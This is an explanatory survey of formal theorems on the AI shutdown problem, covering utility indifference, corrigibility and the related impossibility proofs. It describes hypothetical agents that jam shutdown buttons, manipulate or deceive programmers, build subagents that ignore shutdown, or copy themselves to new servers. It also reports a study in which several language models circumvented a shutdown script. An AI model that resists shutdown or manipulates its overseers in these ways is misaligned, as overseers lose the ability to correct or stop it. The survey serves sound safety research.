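# Impossibility theorems about shutting down AI agents, and the escapes each one closed or left open

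## What the shutdown problem asks, and how a theorem can close an escape

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the problem formally in *Corrigibility* and reported that they knew of no solution. Computer scientists and philosophers have since proved a series of theorems, most of which show that agents of a certain class will interfere with the button or go wrong in some other way. People have responded with designs that a given theorem doesn't cover, and some later theorems apply to agents that earlier ones missed.

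### An agent with an off-switch

Most software does not pose the shutdown problem. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about its operators' ability to switch it off and no means of stopping them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts it with an imagined agent that knows it has an off-switch, has a goal, and can stop people from using the switch. Such an agent could disable the switch, copy itself to new servers, make promises or threats, or block access to its power source. The agent only needs to behave as if it had this knowledge and goal.

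An agent has a reason to interfere with its shutdown because it can achieve very little once it is off. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it in a line often repeated in this literature, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent doesn't need a survival instinct, only a goal such as fetching coffee. Soares and colleagues generalise the point, arguing that an agent that maximises its success at almost any goal has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, since it can usually achieve more by running than by stopping.

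Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that showing staying on serves one goal does not show it serves all of them taken together. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since the coffee argument establishes only a reason to stay on, which other reasons could outweigh.

Thorstad describes some evidence from real systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but left Grok 4 at 72%. The models had been told to finish a harmless task, so the result fits the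 coffee argument, but we can't infer much from it about cases with higher stakes.

### Two lists of requirements

Thornley asks for an agent that meets three requirements, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, adopt the same three:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
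2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues goals competently.

The second requirement rules out both shutdown-averse agents, which reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and shutdown-seeking agents, which reliably try to get it pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that a shutdown-seeking agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately do damage so that its programmers press it. The third requirement keeps the problem from being trivial, since a machine that does nothing meets the other two. Thornley also notes that if the only shutdownable agents are useless, developers may choose useful agents that aren't shutdownable.

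The list in Soares and colleagues' paper is longer. They state it as a set of demands on the agent's utility function, the numerical scale by which it ranks outcomes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates it in terms of behaviour, roughly as follows:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the pressing about.
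4. Any subagents or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises the utility function that its programmers intended for normal operation.

The longer list adds the fourth item. Suppose an agent runs a building site and writes the software that drives the cranes and diggers. If that software ignores the shutdown button, pressing it stops the agent but not the machines. Thornley's three requirements do not cover this case, so a design could meet all of them and still fail the longer list. The fourth item is also in tension with the fifth, because making sure the cranes will stop takes time and effort away from the agent's task. Soares and colleagues leave open how much the agent should divert, but they warn against answering "whatever it takes", because an agent built that way might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

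Both lists assume that "shut down" has a clear meaning. It may not have one on the building site, because halting a crane mid-lift could endanger the people underneath.

Corrigibility, the title of the 2015 paper, covers more than either list. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter or stop it, does not deceive them, and repairs a broken shutdown button or at least reports it. Soares and colleagues chose the button as a small model of the larger problem.

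Thorstad proposes a third list of requirements that applies only when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It replaces the button with any request to shut down, and it drops the ban on causing shutdown because Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it before it does something terrible. The choice of list affects which designs count as failures. For example, Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. That goal is hard to reconcile with Thornley's second requirement but could satisfy all of Thorstad's.

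### Utilities, lotteries and gaps

The theorems use a few terms from decision theory, which can be explained with Thornley's example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. Time passes in steps, and a *trajectory* is a full sequence of states and actions from the start until shutdown. If the agent finds six facts in the first step and two in the second, and someone presses the shutdown button in the third, Thornley writes the trajectory as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩.

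The agent rarely knows which trajectory an action will lead to. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories, based on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that if it leaves the button alone, there is a 0.3 chance that someone presses it soon, ending the work at 8 facts, and a 0.7 chance that the work continues to 20 facts. Those two trajectories and their probabilities form a lottery, even if the agent's beliefs are wrong.

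A *utility function* gives each trajectory a number, with higher numbers for better trajectories. The simplest one for this agent counts facts: 8 for the short trajectory, 20 for the long one. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 20 = 16.4

Now suppose the agent can jam the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.1. The expected utility of jamming is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.8, so an agent that maximises expected utility will jam the button, as in the coffee argument. It will do so even if jamming leaves it with two fewer facts whatever happens, since 16.8 is still more than the 16.4 it expects without jamming.

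Some agents have preferences that no utility function represents, so the later theorems start from preferences instead. Thornley's basic notion is weak preference, which means ranking one option at least as high as another. He uses it to define three other relations.

The agent *strictly prefers* X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but does not weakly prefer Y to X. For example, the fact-finder strictly prefers finding eight facts to finding seven in the same number of steps. Thornley links strict preference to behaviour by assuming that an agent reliably avoids an action when it strictly prefers another available one.

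The agent is *indifferent* between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other. A fact-finder that cares only about the total is indifferent between ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨2, 6, shutdown⟩.

An agent has a *preferential gap* between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other. People seem to have such gaps. For example, someone choosing between becoming a surgeon and becoming a violinist may have no preference, and still have none if the surgeon's salary rises by a hundred dollars.

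A small improvement, like the hundred dollars, also distinguishes a gap from indifference. If the agent is indifferent between the two eight-fact trajectories, any improvement to one, however slight, makes the agent strictly prefer it. Adding one fact to the first, for example, gives ⟨6, 3, shutdown⟩, which the agent prefers to the second. But if the agent has a gap between a short trajectory with 8 facts and a long one with 20, a small improvement may not create a preference between them. The agent prefers a short trajectory with 9 facts to an equally short one with 8, but it may still have no preference between the 9-fact trajectory and the long one.

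An agent that maximises expected utility has no preferential gaps, because its utility function gives every option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Decision theorists call the absence of gaps Completeness. It is one of the axioms in the classic representation theorems, under which an agent's preferences can fit the expected-utility model if and only if they satisfy all the axioms.

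### What a no-go theorem proves

A no-go theorem shows that any agent that meets conditions A, B and C will behave in some unwanted way. An agent that avoids this behaviour must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. An *escape* is a design that does so on purpose. For example, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) proves that two attractive conditions on an agent cannot both hold unless its preferences are circular. It adds that a solution to the shutdown problem may still exist, provided it gives up one of the two conditions.

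Thornley points out that if a theorem's conditions together guarantee that an agent will interfere with its shutdown button, we can be no more confident that a real agent will leave the button alone than we are that it violates at least one condition. He therefore asks of each condition whether we could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. When he first went through the conditions of his own theorems, he found none for which both answers were clearly yes.

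A theorem with fewer or weaker conditions covers more agents, so it can close an escape that an earlier theorem left open. The 2015 theorems assume an agent that maximises expected utility, so they don't cover agents with preferential gaps. The first of Thornley's three theorems does not assume Completeness, so it also applies to agents with gaps wherever they have a strict preference about the button. Anyone who wants to use gaps to escape this theorem has to make sure that no such preference arises.

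A valid proof does not settle whether the agents people build will meet its conditions. Thorstad accepts Thornley's mathematics but disputes one condition, arguing that an agent with some respect for human wishes would not satisfy it once a person has asked the agent to stop. *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related distinction between theorems, which need no substantive assumptions, and arguments that depend on assumptions that may be false.

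An attempted escape can therefore end in one of four ways. It is *ruled out by proof* if every agent of the proposed design meets a theorem's conditions. Audere's result rules out any design meant to satisfy both conditions without circular preferences. An escape is *shown to have a drawback* if it avoids the unwanted behaviour but a theorem or worked example reveals what is lost by using it. For instance, an impatient agent will give up less now to influence the button later, but Thornley argues that impatience also limits how useful the agent can be.

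Other escapes are *argued against without proof*. For example, no theorem rules out training an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thornley argues against relying on this because nobody understands AI systems well enough to check that the dislike is general and strong enough. Better tools for inspecting such systems could weaken that argument. An escape is *left open* if neither a proof nor a persuasive argument has closed it. Thornley's 2024 paper leaves open the option of deliberately violating Completeness.

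### The theorems by date

The entries for 2016 and 2017 include positive results that identify conditions under which an agent does not learn to resist interruption or has a reason to keep its off-switch working.

- 2015, Soares and colleagues: agents that maximise the expectation of a utility function made from a task part and a shutdown part.
- 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises them: agents that learn by trial and error from rewards while people repeatedly interrupt them.
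- 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: agents that are uncertain of their own objective and treat a human's decision to switch them off as evidence about it.
- 2018, Ryan Carey, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports: agents of that same uncertain kind with a mistaken model of the human.
- 2021: agents that maximise a reward for the state they end up in, when people may want to redirect them in more than one way.
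- May 2023, Audere: agents meant to be indifferent to an event such as shutdown and to bet sensibly whenever the bet does not affect its probability.
- 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár: trained agents in situations that their training did not include.
- 2024, Thornley: agents with transitive preferences that do not depend on which other options are available, including some that do not maximise expected utility.
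- November 2024, Garber and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024): agents that share a rational human's payoffs, when neither party sees the whole situation.
- July 2025, Nayebi: agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward and see only part of their environment.
- December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues: agents whose preferences about the shutdown instruction are independent of their preferences about the task.
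- June 2026, Thorstad: no new theorem, but a challenge to the 2023 result of Krakovna and Kramár and to Thornley's first theorem, on behalf of agents that have learned to respect human requests.

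## Balancing the payoffs of shutdown and continued operation: the 2015 theorems

The fact-finding agent has a reason to jam its shutdown button because a long run is worth 20 and a short run only 8. One remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. If an early shutdown were also worth 20, the agent would gain nothing by jamming the button or by pressing it.

The strength of this escape is that equal payoffs give the agent no reason to interfere with the shutdown button, whereas a lock on the button works only until the agent finds a way round it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, expect this indifference to persist even in an agent much more capable than its controllers. Soares and colleagues also prefer to remove the agent's motive rather than penalise interference, since a penalised agent may still search for ways round the penalty.

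### A model with three steps

Soares and colleagues study the idea in a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action, people either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which happened and takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The first action can change the probability of a press, for instance if the agent deceives its programmers or blocks the button.

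The programmers write two utility functions. The task function, N, is their first attempt at stating what they want the agent to do. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. The shutdown function, S, rewards shutting down. A combined function, U, switches between them:

- if nobody presses the button, U = N
- if somebody presses it, U = S

The agent picks its first action to maximise the expected value of U, knowing that it will also use U to pick its second.

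In the simplest version, S gives a payoff c if the agent shuts down at the end and a lower payoff if it doesn't, so the agent always shuts down after a press. The size of c doesn't change the preference that S represents on its own, but it matters within U because the agent weighs c against what it could get from the task.

### How exact the balance has to be

Theorem 1 is about an agent that can choose between a default action and a manipulative action, which makes a press of the shutdown button less likely but also makes the agent do its task somewhat less well. It states that the agent prefers the manipulative action whenever c is below a certain threshold.

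The proof compares two expected utilities. Let v be the value of the default action, as N measures it when nobody presses the button. Let k be the cost of manipulating, so that the manipulative action is worth v − k in the same circumstances. Let q be the probability that the button stays unpressed after the default action, and q + d the probability after the manipulative one, with k and d both greater than zero. The expected utilities are:

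- default action: qv + (1 − q)c
- manipulative action: (q + d)(v − k) + (1 − q − d)c

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves d(v − k − c) − qk. This is positive exactly when

c < v − k − qk/d

and the right-hand side is the threshold.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where a manipulative action makes a press more likely and again sets back the task somewhat. The agent prefers that action when c exceeds a threshold. If manipulation lowers the probability of no press from q to q − d, the same subtraction puts this threshold at v + (q − d)k/d.

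Suppose the default action is worth 10 and leaves a 0.5 probability of a press. The agent has two manipulative actions, each worth 9. One lowers the probability of a press to 0.1 and the other raises it to 0.9. The expected utility of each action depends on the payoff for shutting down:

| Payoff for shutting down | Default action | Preventing a press | Causing a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
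| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

By the formulas, the agent prevents a press if the shutdown payoff is below 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75, and causes one if the payoff is above 10 + (0.1 × 1)/0.4 = 10.25. It therefore prevents the press at a payoff of 6 and causes one at 12. Between the two limits, it leaves the button alone.

The safe range is 2.5 wide because manipulation costs 1 in this example. For a general cost k, with the same probabilities, the safe payoffs run from 10 − 2.25k to 10 + 0.25k. At a cost of 0.1, the range is 9.775 to 10.025. At 0.01, it is 9.9775 to 10.0025, and as the cost approaches zero, only 10 is left. (The range is lopsided because the agent incurs the cost only when the button stays unpressed, which is likely after it has prevented a press and unlikely after it has caused one.) Soares and colleagues note in passing that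 less costly manipulation requires a more exact payoff. This weakens the escape, since a more capable agent will probably find less costly ways to manipulate people.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows the same sensitivity in a simulation. An agent runs a factory that makes petrol cars, worth 2 each, until people press a button that switches production to electric cars. At each step the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven values for an electric car built after the press, from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied for a later press at every value below 2, for an earlier press at every value above 2, and not at all at exactly 2.

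The payoff needed to balance shutdown against continued operation also changes with the agent's prospects. An agent that wins the lottery can achieve much more by continuing, so a payoff that used to balance is now too low and the agent has a reason to prevent its shutdown. After a setback, the payoff is too high. People cannot solve this by waiting to set the payoff until they press the button, because, as Holtman points out, the agent could then lobby them about it. Theorems 1 and 2 thus show that a fixed payoff is very fragile, but they do not apply to a payoff that is continually adjusted to match the agent's prospects exactly.

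### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had already proposed such a payoff in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wanted to defect would first take control of the explosives or of the person. Armstrong suggested adjusting the AI's utility function so that, from any point in its history, it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. For every outcome in which they do, the adjustment subtracts the utility the AI expected from an explosion and adds the utility it expected from surviving. People can make this adjustment without understanding the AI's goal, because both amounts are calculated from the AI's own utility function.

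Soares and colleagues build a variant of this into their model. S can now be any function that rewards shutting down, including one that gives a very low number if the agent leaves dangerous machinery running. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

correction(a) = (expected N if nobody presses, given a) − (expected S if somebody presses, given a)

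The correction includes a bonus that compensates the agent for the task utility it loses by shutting down, which removes its reason to prevent a button press. It also includes a penalty that takes away whatever the agent expected to gain from S, which removes its reason to cause a press.

Suppose S gives 3 for shutting down, far below the 7.75 needed with a fixed payoff. The default action is still worth 10 if the button isn't pressed, so its correction is 10 − 3 = 7, and shutting down after it is worth 3 + 7 = 10. Either manipulative action is worth 9, so its correction is 6, and shutting down after it is worth 9. The agent therefore expects 10 from the default action and 9 from manipulating, however likely a press is.

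Three theorems state what this achieves:

- Theorem 3: once the agent sees that somebody has pressed the button, it chooses its second action exactly as a maximiser of S would.
- Theorem 4: of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected N, given that nobody presses the button.
- Theorem 5: the agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of N would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent also chooses its second action as a maximiser of N would.

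Theorem 3 holds because the correction depends only on the first action. When the agent chooses its second action, the correction adds the same amount to every option and can't affect the choice. Theorem 4 holds because the correction makes the agent's expected utility after a press equal to its expected utility without one, so the probability of a press doesn't affect its expected utility. The agent therefore won't give up any task utility to make a press more or less likely. Theorem 5 follows from Theorem 4.

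The agent in Theorem 5 acts as if nobody will press the button, but it can still predict a press correctly. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives two reasons for changing the agent's values rather than its beliefs. "The button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and a false belief could have unpredictable effects in a very intelligent system.

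However, indifference covers only the event that the designers name. In the comments under Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one reader argued that the AI in the detonator story would still avoid alarming the person watching it, who might cut the power instead. The reader thought it would appear cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong granted that the detonator might make little difference in that case, but suggested that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

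### Theorem 6: no price for obedient subagents

Theorem 4 also has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose the agent on the building site can either write crane software that obeys the shutdown button or save a little time by writing software that ignores it. If nobody presses the button, N gives 99 for the software that obeys it and 100 for the software that ignores it. If somebody does press it, S gives 50 when the cranes stop and −1,000 when they keep moving.

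| Crane software | N, without a press | S, after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. The programmers meant the −1,000 as a deterrent, but the correction cancels it in full, and would also cancel a penalty of a million.

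Theorem 6 generalises the result to any two first actions where one has a higher value of N without a press and the other has a higher value of S after a press. The agent prefers the action with the higher N, however small the gain in N and however large the loss in S. This follows in one step from Theorem 4, which shows that the agent ranks first actions by N alone.

*Utility indifference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, traces the problem to the minus sign in the correction and offers the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the correction by the same amount. The agent's own shutdown code is as much at risk as the cranes, because the agent would delete it for the slightest gain in N. Armstrong calls the agent's willingness to sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain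 now "a feature of the setup, not a bug". Soares and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot meet the longer list's rule about subagents if it acts exactly like a maximiser of N until somebody presses the button.

If obedient subagents took no extra resources to build, the agent would be indifferent between obedient and disobedient ones. The theorem therefore does not imply that the agent seeks out disobedient subagents.

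Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent with this kind of correction neither gains nor loses by deleting it, and they suggest leaving a small fraction of the shutdown utility uncancelled to make the correction more stable. But the payoffs then no longer balance exactly, and Theorems 1 and 2 show that even a slight imbalance gives the agent a reason to manipulate if it loses little by doing so. Holtman attributes part of the failure to the 2015 model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. This objection does not seem to help with the cranes, because their software is already part of the world in the model and the correction still cancels the harm they do.

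### The coin and the arm

The other failure concerns the button itself. Suppose the agent is waiting for the result of a coin toss, and N gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can simply watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, it values each action by the expected N in the cases where nobody and nothing presses the button:

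- watching: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- building the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the average payoff over those cases is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent 10 in compensation. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if building it lowered its payoff by nearly 5. The coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm's only effect for the programmers is that the agent shuts itself down in those cases.

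This is consistent with Theorem 4, which shows that the agent will give up nothing to make a press more or less likely. The arm makes a press more likely, but the agent values it because it ties the press to bad outcomes. The manipulative actions in Theorems 1 and 2 all lower expected N, whereas the arm raises it from 5 to 10. Soares and colleagues had warned that their description of manipulative actions was neither necessary nor sufficient, and the arm is a case it misses.

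By the same reasoning, the agent will remove an existing arm that presses the button on heads. Utility indifference in this form therefore gives the agent reasons both to cause and to prevent a press, which violates the second of Thornley's requirements and two items on the longer list.

Soares and colleagues describe more dangerous cases than the coin and the arm. An agent could take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed after every result except the best one. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment so that people would press it, as a shutdown-seeking agent might. And if it expected people to shut it down after very good news, as measured by N, it would have a reason to change those people.

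A version of this objection predates the 2015 paper. In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader described a lottery with a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of winning 99, for an average value of 0. Someone indifferent to dying could buy a ticket, arrange to be killed if it lost, and value the plan at 99, since every surviving version of them would have won. Armstrong replied that his method makes the AI indifferent to one random event, such as a quantum measurement inside the detonator, and compares only outcomes with the same history up to that event. By then the ticket has already lost, whether or not the explosives go off, so the plan gains nothing, and the reader agreed. But this reply works only if the agent cannot influence the event, and the agent in the 2015 model can influence whether its button is pressed.

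### What the authors left open

Soares and colleagues conjectured that no simple combination of N and S of this kind can meet all their demands, but they proved only that one formula fails. They say that Armstrong's own version avoids the subagent problem, although an agent built that way would still take bad gambles. Armstrong is more cautious about the problems they raise, writing only that a small tweak may resolve them.

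They were more hopeful about the coin than about the cranes. Building the arm reminded them of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for encouraging people to manage the news. An agent might avoid this mistake by reasoning counterfactually. If the coin landed tails and the arm pressed the button, the agent would ask what would have happened without the press. The coin would still have landed tails, so the agent would be due no compensation and would gain nothing from the arm. The authors left the details to future work.

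They saw no comparable repair for Theorem 6, because indifference relies on compensating the agent for whatever it loses through shutdown. They suggested that solutions might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether, but did not know what could replace it.

In later work, Nayebi presents an impossibility result as a generalisation of the 2015 theorems, in a setting where the agent can also tamper with its own reward. Holtman instead offers a corrected design meant to satisfy all five items on the longer list, and Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes one that satisfies every item except the rule about subagents, which an extension addresses.

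## Other ways of making an agent indifferent to shutdown, and theorems that cover them

The 2015 theorems cover only one way of combining the task function N with the shutdown function S. The physicist Max Tegmark asked whether every combined utility function has the same bad consequences.

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, answered that the question is either trivial or underspecified. In the three-step model, the agent must act like a maximiser of S after a press and of N otherwise, which settles its second action. In the 2015 design, its first action is the one with the highest expected N, given that nobody presses the button. Many utility functions lead to exactly these choices, and an agent with any of them builds the arm that presses the button on tails. So if "acting like a maximiser of N until the press" means what it meant in 2015, every such function fails and the question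 is trivial.

If the phrase means something else, there is nothing to prove until someone says which rule for choosing the first action would be acceptable. Fallenstein considered that a philosophical question. The best argument for the escape is that the 2015 failures come from one rule, and other rules are available. Two later theorems limit what those other rules can achieve.

### Rewards for where the agent ends up

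*Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (Turner, 2021) studies an agent that people want to redirect rather than switch off. The agent acts for ten steps and then gets a single reward that depends on its final state. It starts at place B and can also go to A or C. People are about to correct it, and once they do, it can only go to A. But it can first disable the correction and stay free to move between the three places until the episode ends.

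Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its best plans allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

If the reward can depend on both the place and whether people corrected the agent, there are four possible endings: A after a correction, or A, B or C after the agent disables correction. The agent is strictly corrigible only if the corrected ending has a higher reward than each of the other three. For any four reward values, this is true in at most 1/4 of the ways to assign them to the endings.

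If the reward depends only on the place, A is worth the same with or without a correction, leaving three values to assign. If these all differ, A ranks highest in 1/3 of the orderings. Even so, the agent is only weakly corrigible, because it could just as well disable the correction and walk to A by itself. With n places instead of three, the fractions become 1/(n + 1) and 1/n, so in a world with 99 places only about one ordering in a hundred works.

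Designers could try to deliberately choose one of the few reward functions that work, but A was already the best destination for an agent with such a reward. Correcting the agent to A therefore doesn't change its preferred destination, and people want to be able to correct an agent because they may have chosen its destination badly.

Turner therefore asks for an agent that accepts a correction to A, to B or to C, whichever people decide on. Write r(X) for the reward for finishing at X, and suppose again that only the place counts. For strict corrigibility to C, the agent must get more from C than from the best place it could reach by disabling the correction:

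r(C) > max(r(A), r(B), r(C))

The right-hand side is at least r(C), so this is impossible. Weak corrigibility replaces > with ≥, but the inequality has to hold for all three corrections. This forces r(A), r(B) and r(C) to be equal, so the agent has no reason to do anything in particular.

If the reward also depends on the correction, with 1 for every corrected ending and 0 for every other, the agent accepts any correction. But in an environment where people will leave it alone unless it manipulates them into correcting it, it will manipulate them to get the same reward. To behave well in both environments, it would have to prefer corrected endings in one and not in the other. An agent that maximises expected reward for its final state can't do this, because its ranking of endings is the same in every environment. The paper's title refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose representation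 theorem links such rankings to expected utility.

A commenter on the post proposed giving the agent equal value for being corrected and for being left alone, and less for disabling the correction. The agent would then have no reason to disable the correction or manipulate anyone. Turner replied that manipulation would still be tied for best, so the agent would not be strictly corrigible. The proposal is a form of utility indifference, and Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper show how easily such a tie breaks.

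### Rewards for histories and for changed abilities

Turner's proof covers agents that care only about where they end up. Another comment on the post describes an agent the proof doesn't cover, which walks right along a corridor when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If people flip the switch to L and then back to R, the agent passes the same spot more than once with the switch in the same position. Values attached to states alone can't explain this, because the value would have to keep rising as the agent moved, yet be the same each time the agent returned to the same state.

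A utility function over whole trajectories avoids this problem because it can give a low score to any trajectory in which the agent disables a correction. Turner considered penalising the disabling action and called it "a hacky prohibition". One commenter answered that the result may show that we need hacky prohibitions, since corrigibility is a preference about how the agent reaches an outcome, not about which outcome it reaches. That seems the right reading of the theorem. But a prohibition works only against the methods of interference it describes, and a capable agent may find others.

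Turner suggests letting the reward depend on how the environment works. Attainable utility preservation, a method he had worked on earlier, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose people will switch the agent off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. If it did nothing, it would soon be unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch would leave it far more capable than doing nothing would, so the penalty is heavy. In an environment where nobody plans to switch it off, the same rule gives it no reason to seek shutdown.

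This agent escapes the theorem because its ranking of endings varies with the environment. But it works only in a narrow range of cases, in which doing nothing leads to immediate shutdown, and Turner doesn't regard it as a solution.

In May 2023 Turner added a note describing the post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that real systems don't follow optimal policies, and that reward in training mainly updates a network and does not become its goal. If he is right, we can infer little from the fractions of 1/4 and 1/3 about how likely a trained system is to resist correction. The impossibility result for final-state rewards still holds for any agent that does maximise such a reward.

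### Audere's theorem

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* covers a much wider class of agents. It concerns preferences between actions, and it doesn't matter what produces them. Let U be a utility function that measures how well things go, and take some event, such as a button press, to which the agent should be indifferent. Audere states two conditions:

- *Weak indifference condition*: if action A has higher expected U than action B when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers A to B.
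- *Sane pure bets condition*: if A and B make the event equally likely, and A has higher expected U, the agent prefers A to B.

An agent that violates the weak indifference condition may choose an action that is worse whether or not somebody presses the button, apparently to change the chance of a press. The sane pure bets condition requires ordinary competence when the agent's choice does not affect that chance.

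The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it can bet on the war by sending a courier to either country. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who urges the king he visits to surrender, so that king's country will probably lose. He charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits. In the table, the first letter of each action stands for the country he visits and the second for the country the agent bets on.

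| Action | Chance that Northland wins | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose an agent meets both conditions.

1. NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, and NS has the higher expected U, 0.8 against 0.1. By the sane pure bets condition, the agent prefers NS to NN.
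2. SS is better than NS whoever wins: 0.0 against −0.1 if it is Northland, and 1.0 against 0.9 if it is Southland. By the weak indifference condition, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN give Northland the same chance of winning, and SN has the higher expected U, again 0.8 against 0.1. By the sane pure bets condition, the agent prefers SN to SS.
4. NN is better than SN whoever wins: 1.0 against 0.9, and 0.0 against −0.1. By the weak indifference condition, the agent prefers NN to SN.

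The agent therefore prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN, which is a cycle. Whichever action it chooses, it prefers another, and someone could charge it a little for each switch.

One commenter mapped the story onto the shutdown problem. Northland's victory stands for the button staying unpressed. Visiting Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, which will probably lead people to press the button. A bet on Northland is an investment that takes a long time to pay off, such as a factory. A bet on Southland is cautious work that people can interrupt without loss.

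The payoffs in the table can be constructed from any two outcomes that U values differently. If U is rescaled so that the better outcome is worth 1.0 and the worse one −0.1, lotteries between them can have any expected utility in between, including 0.0 and 0.9. An agent may never face such a choice, but no design can guarantee both conditions in every situation without circular preferences.

The proof does not require the agent to maximise expected utility or satisfy Completeness. Both of the theorem's conditions require strict preferences, so an agent with a preferential gap between NS and SS, for example, violates one of them. The theorem therefore covers agents with no preference between shorter and longer trajectories.

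Audere also derives the weak indifference condition from one that may seem more natural. Under this condition, the agent is indifferent between two actions that do equally well when the event happens and equally well when it doesn't. Suppose A does better than B in both cases, and let C be an action with A's payoffs but B's chance of the event. C has higher expected U than B and leaves the chance unchanged, so by the sane pure bets condition the agent prefers C to B. It is indifferent between A and C, so it prefers A to B. Combining the more natural condition with sane pure bets therefore leads to the same circle.

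### A bet on the button

The agent from the 2015 paper satisfies the weak indifference condition because it ranks its first actions by expected N given that nobody presses the button. It must therefore bet badly in some situation, which Audere identifies.

Suppose N counts the paperclips that exist a year from now. Somebody offers the agent a bet on whether its button will be pressed. The bet stays in a sealed container for 364 days, so it can't affect whether anyone presses the button. The agent wins one paperclip if nobody presses it, and a researcher destroys a million if somebody does. The agent accepts, because it compares its options only in the cases where the button stays unpressed, and in those it gains a paperclip. It would accept even if the chance of a press were 99%, when the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average.

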